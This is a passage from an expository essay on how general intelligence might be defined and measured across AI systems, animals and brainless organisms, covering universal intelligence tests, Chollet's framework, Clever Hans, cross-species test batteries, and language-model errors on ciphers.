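Human influence therefore remains in a formula that does not refer to humans. A tester would probably pick a machine that programmers find natural, and that machine would give short programs, and so large weights, to the environments that people find easy to describe.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

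Another piece of mathematics seems to rule out general intelligence. Suppose someone has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is 0 in half of them, and no method can be right more than half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s, generalise this. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on examples it has not yet seen. A related theorem about search shows that, averaged over all possible landscapes, walking downhill is no better than walking uphill for finding the lowest point.

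Goldfeder and colleagues use these theorems to argue that an AI able to do anything computable is not a feasible goal. Legg and Hutter had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the theorems do not apply to Υ because it does not weight all environments equally.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, supports neither side completely. He assumes that all problems are equally likely only as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim about the world. But he also denies that giving problems unequal weights is enough to justify a method. A method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets, so anyone who prefers one method has to argue that the world contains the right problems for it. Wolpert applies this even to the standard scientific practice of trusting whichever theory has best predicted new data. Over all possible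 problems, a scientist who trusts the theory with the worst record succeeds just as often. Our confidence in the standard practice therefore rests on an assumption about the world that is very hard to write down.

Real problems seem to be of a special kind. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an exact condition for the standard result that all search methods perform equally over a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the values of any problem among its locations must always give another problem in the set. They argue that problems met in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For instance, shuffling the heights of a real landscape would destroy its hills and valleys.

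Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a similar point about learning. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas files of real data usually shrink a great deal. Very different subjects also seem to share the regularities that make this possible. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into the form of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the images did not depict anything.

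The theorems rule out a mind that does better than chance on average over all logically possible problems, but they allow one that succeeds at a very wide range of problems with some structure in common. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that our world supplies such problems is empirical, as Wolpert would insist. A claim of general intelligence is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which environments it covers.

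### From the formula to a test

The first usable test of this kind, the C-Test, came before the formula. José Hernández-Orallo designed it in the late 1990s. It asks for the missing letter in series such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _". The answer is g because two series alternate, with a, z, y, x going backwards and a, c, e, g going forwards in steps of two. Each item has a calculated complexity, which is 12 in this example. Hernández-Orallo could calculate it because he used a variant of K that also counts a program's running time, so the search does not have to run forever. Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results.

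A machine could do well on such series and be useless at anything else. Legg and Hutter object to giving machines ordinary IQ tests for the same reason, since a set of special routines for number series and verbal analogies might score respectably. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds that success at complex but specific tasks, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does not measure a machine's intelligence either. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted the subject to act in an environment and learn from the results, as Υ requires. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical version, and notes that a computer can only approach the true value of Υ, so building a test from it is not straightforward.

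Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test meant for any subject. In their slides on the test, they remark that evaluation gets harder the less we know about the examinee. A tester who knows nothing about the subject doesn't know whether to begin with trivial exercises or very hard ones, or whether the subject needs a second or an hour for each action. The test therefore adapts its exercises to the subject's performance. The tester can stop at any moment and get an estimate, which is more accurate the longer the test has run. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the hope was that science would one day be able to measure apes, humans and machines in one universal and practical way.

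The team then built a prototype that generated its environments at random, with simple ones more probable, instead of using mazes or other tasks that a person had picked. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) first applied this approach to a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports that people and the algorithm got similar scores on the same exercises.

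The test could not separate the algorithm from the people, although the people clearly had far more general intelligence. They could also hold a conversation, cook a meal and find their way home, whereas the algorithm could do almost nothing outside such exercises. The test therefore lacked construct validity, which makes the result less exciting than it would be from a test that everyone trusted.

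The failure could have several causes. A small environment drawn at random is unlikely to contain solid objects, language or other people, so most of what a person knows is useless there. A short exercise also does not test the ability to apply a lesson from one situation to another. Legg and Hutter had foreseen that people might not score unusually high on Υ, so the prototype may have been a fair approximation of the formula. If so, the problem is the weights, which favour tiny environments where a general intelligence has little to do.

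The team kept pursuing the aim. A year later, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) observed that every cognitive test in use lacked either a mathematical foundation or the ability to handle every kind of subject, and that most lacked both.

### Chollet's case for a human frame of reference

The AI researcher François Chollet concluded that the aim itself was mistaken. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalising is difficult when the test tasks differ greatly from the practice tasks.

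On this view, skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can increase it by building in knowledge or adding practice. If two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Υ partly accounts for learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns, but Υ makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter also decline to give credit for using less computing power. If a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

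Chollet bases his argument for a human standard on the no-free-lunch theorems. Since no system is efficient at learning everything, a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks. People have a limited range too. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route, although the two problems are mathematically similar. A fair comparison of efficiency also requires both systems to start with similar priors, and we know most about the priors that people are born with. Chollet concludes that we can currently make meaningful assessments only on tasks relevant to humans, so a human frame of reference is necessary as well as legitimate. He designed the ARC puzzles to put this into practice.

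Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014), in *Universal psychometrics*, had already proposed the opposite programme, measuring cognitive abilities across a "machine kingdom" that includes animals, people, computers and combinations of them. A tester defines a task and its difficulty in terms of computation, then finds an interface that suits the subject. For example, a task that one subject does by sight might be presented to another by smell.

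From this point of view, Chollet has shown that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks and stated priors, but not that these have to be human. Someone could list the problems that matter to an octopus, estimate what octopuses know at hatching, and apply Chollet's definition unchanged. A person would probably be rather slow to learn some of those tasks. This would be difficult in practice because we know much less about an octopus's priors than about human ones, and we may know nothing about the priors of a system of unknown origin.

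The failed trial supports Chollet on one point. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues could see that something was wrong with their test only because it included people, whose general intelligence was not in doubt. Early thermometer makers similarly used freezing and boiling water as fixed points, without taking temperature to mean likeness to water. A test for unfamiliar minds can hardly do without a human fixed point, but it can still include tasks that no person can do.

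### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Chollet takes the limits of human intelligence as a reason to measure within them, but the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks they are a reason to drop the idea of general intelligence. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun said on a podcast, "There is no such thing as general intelligence," as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He says humans are weak at chess because we lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

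In an earlier interview, LeCun supported his view with an argument about vision. If the signals from the eye are treated as a million bits, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible patterns and 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> ways of sorting them into two classes. A brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of these. He also imagined a device that scrambles the image before it reaches the brain. Points close together in the world would then end up far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, so the brain would probably never learn to see properly again.

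Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He objected that LeCun confuses general with universal intelligence, though he conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. He thought the chess example supported the generality of human intelligence, because even if Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

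LeCun's large number proves less than it seems to. Almost all those ways of sorting patterns are pure noise, like the random strings that Goldblum and colleagues could not compress, so no finite learner could master them. The scrambled image is a much better example, because scrambling rearranges the information without destroying any. A network without built-in local connections could learn from scrambled pictures as easily as from normal ones. Local connections may well be an incidental feature, then, useful for eyes like ours but not necessary for seeing, let alone for general intelligence.

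Hassabis's historical examples are more persuasive than his appeal to what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, because aircraft are very unlike anything our ancestors had to deal with. But these achievements took many people with paper, instruments and schools, so they are weaker evidence about what a single brain can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, restated his position in their February 2026 paper. They propose replacing artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his human benchmark and add tasks that people cannot do, as long as these have some utility. They leave open how to define utility, and whoever defines it will be choosing the range of tasks, much as Legg and Hutter's tester has to choose a reference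 machine.

### Recognising an agent in the first place

To use any of the measures so far, a tester must already have an agent to test, and know which events are its actions and what it counts as a reward. This is easy with a person or a dog. Legg and Hutter admit that the physical universe contains no reward signals as such, and that humans interpret events as good or bad internally. They also accept that something might be intelligent without pursuing any goal, but its intelligence would then be unobservable. We might not know whether an unfamiliar system pursues any goal.

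Daniel Dennett described two ways to explain what a thing does. From the physical stance, we explain a planet's path by its mass and the forces on it. From the intentional stance, we explain a cat's path across a garden by saying it wants a bird and believes the bird is behind the hedge. Each stance suits some things better than others, and the intentional stance is worth adopting where it predicts behaviour well.

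*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a method for judging from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent. The paper calls a system a "device" if we describe it by a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if we describe it by the function it optimises, which is roughly its goal. An observer records the system's behaviour, works out how probable that behaviour would be under each kind of description, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. This gives the probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates the method with the paths of an object moving around a simple grid.

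As an invented example, suppose an observer at first thinks the two descriptions equally likely. The object then makes five moves, all on the shortest path to a certain square. If each move has a probability of 0.8 under the description with a goal and 0.5 under the best fixed mapping, the goal is favoured by 1.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 to 1. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 91%. After twenty such moves, it would be above 99.9%.

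The calculation uses only behaviour, so it could in principle apply to a slime mould, a robot or a signal from space. But with enough ingenuity we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. A stone rolling downhill, for example, could be an agent whose only goal is to be lower. Conversely, a long enough list of inputs and outputs can reproduce any agent's behaviour over any period we observe. To get a sensible answer, the observer has to treat complicated descriptions as less probable from the start, and how complicated a description is depends on the language it is in. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the probability subjective and, in their subtitle, describe the definition as "relative".

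The observer also has to think of the right goal. If a system has a goal the observer hasn't considered, a fixed mapping may explain even very skilful behaviour better, and the observer will mistake an agent for a device. This is a serious risk with a mind unlike ours, whose goals we may never have imagined. Watching for longer may not help, but interfering might. If the system keeps finding new routes to the same square each time someone blocks its path, a goal quickly becomes the simpler explanation, even if nobody can say why anything would want to go there.

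## Experiments on animals and on organisms without brains

### Clever Hans

Psychologists also exposed a famous mistake in animal testing by interfering with a system to see what changed. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, did not appear to be cheating, because Hans could perform when von Osten was away. Mitchell recounts that an inquiry in 1904 concluded that the abilities were genuine.

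In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he overturned that conclusion. He first separated what the horse knew from what the questioner knew. He held up numbered cards, sometimes angled so that only Hans could see the numbers. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

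Hans was therefore getting his answers from the people around him. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that a person only thought, and he tested this by blocking the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the sound and all 28 right when it could reach him. When Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered. Hans also did just as well when nobody asked the question, even silently, so von Osten's results had evidently come from his own expectations.

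Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to test whether he needed to see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both, so discomfort does not explain the failures. With an earlier, smaller pair, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peeked, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted these 39 as tests without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see anyone.

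Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. A questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, which started the tapping, and jerked their head up a little at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst could then control the horse at will. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the twentieth tap, Hans tapped 20. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place and tapped while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed doing so.

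Hans's mistakes had helped to convince people that he could count, because they looked like slips in counting. He was often out by one, and sometimes drew back his hoof just before an extra tap, as if correcting himself. Pfungst found that this happened whenever the questioner's head-jerk came slightly late. Hans was reacting to these tiny movements rather than counting, and could do so from up to three and a half metres away. Nobody had thought of testing for this remarkable ability.

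### Morgan's canon and its critics

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule against this kind of mistake in 1894. Morgan's canon says that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen that Tony used to push his head through the railings to look at the road, and that one day he happened to lift the latch. A passer-by who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

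Stories about animals still require this kind of caution. The 2025 study *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* mentions reports that captive elephants stuff mud into the bells around their necks, possibly so that their handlers can't find them later that night. That would be impressive planning, but the elephants might also do it because the noise annoys them, and we can't tell which from the story alone.

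Morgan's canon guards against anthropomorphism but encourages anthropocentrism. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see human-like traits in animals "anthropodenial". He argued that for our close relatives, an explanation that involves higher mental abilities may be the simpler one. If a chimpanzee and a person behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that two evolved separately. This argument is good for chimpanzees but much weaker for octopuses, and it does not apply to machines, which share no ancestors with us.

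In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a further bias, which he named "anthropofabulation": holding animals to an inflated picture of human performance. When a chimpanzee predicts what a rival will do, for example, sceptics object that it may only be reacting to the rival's face and posture, without understanding what the rival sees or wants. But people also react to faces and postures, mostly without noticing, and may seldom reason about anyone's mind. Buckner argues that animals should be compared with what people actually do in the same situation.

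Morgan later added that the canon allows an explanation in terms of a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the species has that faculty. Pfungst's method avoids both biases more directly, by testing a case where the two explanations predict different results. If Hans had been able to add, he would have answered equally well whether or not anyone else knew the sum.

### Able animals that fail

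In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why elephants had done poorly in earlier studies on problems that require insight, meaning a sudden solution without trial and error, even though they have large brains and use tools. Some researchers blamed the elephant's brain, whose large and loosely packed neurons might make it slow.

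The team gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington bamboo sticks and put fruit out of reach. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks, but never used them to reach for the fruit. The team then hung fruit overhead in the yard and added something to stand on. The two females never moved their metal tub. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, did not use his plastic cube for six sessions. In the seventh, he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the fruit. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to look inside an object fixed to a tree. Later he fetched it from a passage where it was out of sight from the entrance, and when the team took it away, he stood on a tractor tyre or a large ball instead.

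Foerder and colleagues think the stick itself was the problem. An elephant's trunk is also its nose, and the tip is as sensitive as a human fingertip. When the trunk holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel the food it is reaching for. Earlier testers had treated the trunk as a hand. Standing on a box brings the elephant closer to the food and leaves its trunk free to smell and feel.

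This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three elephants failed with the tub as well. It is also debatable whether Kandula had an insight. Keepers had trained him to stand on a tub and had seen him push objects around, though nobody had taught him to combine the two to get food. *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* notes that pigeons can solve seemingly complex problems by chaining steps they have already learned. In the best-known case, from the 1980s, Robert Epstein's team taught pigeons to push a box and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach, the birds pushed the box beneath it and climbed up. One definition collected in *The irreconcilability of insight* describes insight as a spontaneous combination of learned steps, while another requires the animal to imagine the solution before it acts.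 More tests with sticks would not have revealed Kandula's ability, whatever we call it.

The mirror test has produced a sharper dispute. Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970, when he marked the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees and found that they touched the marks after seeing themselves in a mirror. In 2019 Masanori Kohda's team reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, could pass. The team injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror, and three of four fish scraped their throats after looking at their reflections.

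Gallup and other critics objected that a brown mark looks like a parasite, which a cleaner wrasse notices anyway, and that the fish might have felt the injection. Kohda's team responded with new controls in 2022. All 14 new fish scraped a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. They didn't scrape in response to blue or green marks, or to the sight of another fish with a brown mark. The last control is the most informative, because a fish merely reacting to the sight of a parasite should have scraped in that case too.

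The fish's responses to marks of different colours can support either side. A sceptic may say that a fish that recognises itself should investigate any strange mark, but a fair test may need a mark that the species cares about. The fish probably do connect the reflection with their own bodies. Whether they have any concept of themselves is a separate question, and Kohda's team concluded that we must revise our view of either animal self-awareness or what the mirror test measures.

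### One set of tests for several species

A single task may happen to suit one species, so some researchers give several species a battery of tasks. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under one of several cups and then moved the cups. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

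On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at tracking a reward when the cups changed places, at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach things. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that a special set of social skills sets small children apart and later allows them to acquire everything else from their culture.

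De Waal objected that only the children faced a tester of their own species, and they also had a parent in the room. The apes had grown up with human carers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Research on ravens suggests how large the effect could be. Young ravens begin to follow another raven's gaze at about eight weeks old but do not follow a person's gaze until about seven weeks later, so a tester who used only human faces would date the ability about seven weeks too late.

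That result comes from *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the battery for birds that point with their beaks. The study tested eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one dropped out after refusing to take part. The ravens did as well at 4 months as at 16. They performed similarly to the apes on quantity tasks and most social tasks, slightly worse on some causal and communication tasks, and clearly worse on spatial tasks.

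The poor spatial scores are surprising, because ravens hide food in many places and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. Ravens do rob each other's stores, but the team did not test this idea. When another team gave the battery to four species of parrot, the birds performed at chance on nearly every task, although parrots have done very well in other experiments. The people who tested these parrots had not raised them by hand. A low score on a battery used across species may therefore reflect the animal's relationship with the tester as much as its abilities.

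The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, defend part of this claim. They attribute apparent differences in kind to the context of the test, but they think that species differ in how much a tester has to adjust the context before an ability appears. This view can make failures too easy to excuse. It is also useful, because an ability that appears only under carefully arranged conditions is less general than one that appears almost anywhere. But people arrange the conditions, and they tend to treat the conditions that suit humans as "almost anywhere".

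### The general factor in animals

Another way to look for general intelligence in a species is to test whether individuals that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, as people do. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for such a general factor, g, in animals. The evidence is strongest in mice. In most studies, one factor accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in performance on tasks such as learning a maze and telling smells apart. Mice with higher g also do better on tests of reasoning, and training their working memory increases g. Differences in fearfulness do not seem to explain the factor.

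The results for apes conflict. Herrmann's team reanalysed the scores of their chimpanzees and children and found no single factor in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave 99 other chimpanzees 13 of the 16 tasks in slightly modified form and found one. About half of its variation was heritable, and the results held up when most of the animals took the tests again two years later. The first analysis is weak evidence against g in chimpanzees, because it didn't detect g in children either, and psychologists have found g in people again and again. Burkart and colleagues note that human test batteries don't usually include social tasks, but they do not think this fully explains the children's result.

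A positive finding is also hard to interpret. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of the mind. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. If some mice in a colony were healthier than others, they would probably do better on every test, and a general factor would appear even if no mouse could do anything beyond the few things all mice do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that g is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any one member is.

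The tests may also overlap. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that a general factor could appear if the animals solved every task by associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another). *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that people may be more likely to look for a rule. If so, the same statistical pattern would have different causes in different species. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) notes that the usual factor methods can mislead when researchers apply them incorrectly.

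Newer studies continue to find a common factor in animals' test results. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report one in pigeons, which often take the same kinds of test as people and other primates. A 2024 study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, also found one in dogs, but described it as only a statistical construct until further evidence connects it with general intelligence. As a first step, the study compared the factor with the dogs' tendency to explore.

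Comparisons between species come closer to showing how wide a range of problems an animal can handle. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 62 primate species that used published reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the differences, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. This is fairly good evidence that primate species differ in something broader than any one of these skills. The same factor may not make sense for an animal that has no use for tools.

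### Similar abilities in different brains

Ravens and apes evolved their shared abilities separately. Pika and colleagues note that the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, and that their brains have since become very different. Much of a mammal's thinking depends on the cortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that birds do not have. But the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include ravens) contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size.

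Bird and mammal brains also have similarities, and until recently it was unclear whether they were inherited from a common ancestor. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno's group compared how chick, mouse and gecko brains develop. They found that similar sensory circuits in birds and mammals are built from neurons that form at different times and places, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Even if some of these circuits were inherited, general intelligence does not require a six-layered cortex.

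Octopuses are much more distant relatives, and our last common ancestor with them probably lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. About two-thirds of an octopus's 500 million or so neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still extend normally when stimulated. The central brain does have some control over the arms. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. The route went out of the water, so the arm could not find the food by taste, and the animal had to guide it by sight. Most of the octopuses learned to do so. An intelligent animal apparently does not need most of its neurons in one place, though nobody has shown that octopuses can do as wide a range of things as apes.

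Studying these animals cannot show whether a mind needs neurons, since they all have them and use many of the same chemicals to send signals. They also all have to deal with gravity, solid objects, food and enemies, so their similar abilities may reflect similar problems. Ravens and apes share social problems as well. *Why are ravens smart?* (Bugnyar, 2023) describes ravens that meet repeatedly at feeding sites and form groups with a hierarchy of rank. According to *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in birds?*, ravens know about relationships between other ravens, much as monkeys and hyenas know about relationships in their own groups. Octopuses mostly live alone, which suggests that an animal can become flexible without group life. A machine need not face any of these physical or social problems.

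### Slime moulds and cells

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. It is a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and then put food at two points, with four possible routes between them. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single thick tube connected the two food sources by the shortest route or close to it. Nakagaki's team called this a "primitive intelligence".

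The organism can find a short route without comparing routes. Fluid flows back and forth through its tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker while the others shrink. A short tube between two pieces of food carries more fluid than a long one, so it remains. Water running downhill also finds a good route without any intelligence, so one success in a maze can't show whether intelligence was involved.

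In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues put food behind a U-shaped barrier, so that a slime mould heading straight for it would get stuck. Slime moulds leave slime wherever they go and avoid places that already have slime on them. 96% of them reached the food, but only 33% did when the team covered the whole surface with slime beforehand. The trail therefore works as a memory outside the body. This is more flexible than running water, but it is still only a few simple tricks for finding food, and the slime mould is much less general than a crow.

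The biologist Michael Levin wants to extend the search to the cells and tissues inside larger organisms. He asks what goal a system pursues and how well it can reach that goal by another route when something blocks the first. In 2012 his group disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles became frogs, these parts moved along unusual paths and formed largely normal faces. Levin compares systems by the size of the largest goal they can pursue in space and time, which he calls a cognitive light cone. A bacterium's goals extend over a tiny distance and a short time. A dog's goals extend further, and a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after their death.

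One objection is that a thermostat also corrects disturbances. Levin accepts this and places the thermostat near the bottom of a continuous scale. In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams, writing about similar claims for plants and bacteria, argued that an organism can process information without cognition. If every self-correcting process counts as a mind, the word "mind" no longer distinguishes a frog from its developing face. We can describe nearly anything as having a goal, so the description is justified only if it helps us predict something.

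Levin's better evidence is of that kind. His group briefly altered the electrical signals in pieces of flatworm and got worms with two heads. When they cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces regrew two heads, although the genes had not changed. Levin says the treatment rewrote the goal of the tissue's repair, and this way of thinking helped his group devise the experiment. A critic can still describe the tissue as an electrical circuit with two stable states, and both descriptions predict the result.

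Even if tissues have goals, general intelligence by definition requires reaching many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. A developing face reaches one goal from many starting points. The most interesting case is therefore one in which cells cope with something new. Flatworms lose their heads in a solution of barium chloride, then grow new heads that tolerate it. Their ancestors probably never met so much barium, so this particular response is unlikely to have evolved. Flatworms may instead have evolved a more general response to damage that also works against barium. Finding out how far that response extends would require testing many unrelated poisons.

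### Herzing's profile

Denise Herzing, who studies wild dolphins, proposed in 2014 that we stop ranking other species, including any extraterrestrial ones, by how close their intelligence comes to ours. She suggested a profile with five scales instead: brain size relative to body size, the complexity of the species' signals, differences between individuals, the complexity of social life, and interaction with other species. She tried it on dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines, and each got a different profile rather than a place in a single ranking.

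Such a profile can record a strength that humans lack, but someone still has to choose the scales. Herzing's would suit a dolphin well, but a solitary animal will score low for social life however well it solves problems. Several of the scales describe how a species lives, which is weak evidence of how many kinds of problem it can solve. The scale for relative brain size gives no sensible score for a slime mould or for any extraterrestrial without a brain.

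## Experiments on how AI errors and strategies differ from human ones

### Three human limits

Engineers know roughly what an AI system learned from and what its training rewarded, while nobody can look up what an octopus's ancestors had to learn. Researchers can therefore predict how an AI system's behaviour should differ from ours before they test it. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) bases a general prediction on three limits that all people share but computers need not have.

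A human lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and people must learn some things, such as how to recognise a dangerous animal, from only a few examples. We therefore depend on good inductive biases, which are the factors other than data that steer a learner towards a conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion words and fragments of words. A person talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. A system with that much data has less need of good biases. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution shaped our biases before we were born, and Griffiths suggests treating evolution as a kind of earlier training.

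People also have to think with one brain of fixed size, so they break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of Rubik's cube aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and need about 50 moves. Their methods fit in a short booklet. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but these solutions have so little structure that storing them takes a gigantic lookup table. Go experts have called some AI programs' moves alien because they could not see what the moves were for. The programs had chosen them for a small expected advantage many moves later. Griffiths concludes that subgoals result from limited computation and are not a necessary part of intelligence.

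The third limit is communication. We cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so we talk, teach, write and set up institutions that outlive us. A computer can directly copy what one system has learned into another, or combine the experience of many systems running at once.

Griffiths does not list tests, but an observer could look for a sign of each change:

| Change when a limit is lifted | What people do instead | Observable sign |
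|---|---|---|
| Copying | Teach | Every copy gains a new skill at once, and all share the same mistakes |
| Parallel work | Divide the labour and talk about it | The system gains more than a day's experience in a day |
| Huge recall | Use rules of thumb and subgoals | It knows obscure details, and its solutions have no recognisable stages |
| Less pressure to learn from few examples | Rely on strong expectations | It does well where training data is plentiful and badly on rare versions of the same task |

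Experiments are hardly needed to show that AI models can be copied and work in parallel, since anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a model. Most experiments so far study the effects of training on vast amounts of data.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Griffiths also helped to test language models for such effects. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text would do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

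One such task is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct solution, whether or not it is a sentence that anyone would write. To see why likelihood might still matter, we can treat decoding as a problem for Bayes' rule:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If the system decodes perfectly, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the second term can't change the result. But if its decoding is slightly uncertain, several candidates remain possible, and the system will tend to choose the most common one.

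McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the least likely ones. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

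In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a message by moving each letter 12 places instead of 13. The 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common online, because people use it to hide spoilers. The right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A person who miscounted would probably get some letters wrong and end up with gibberish.

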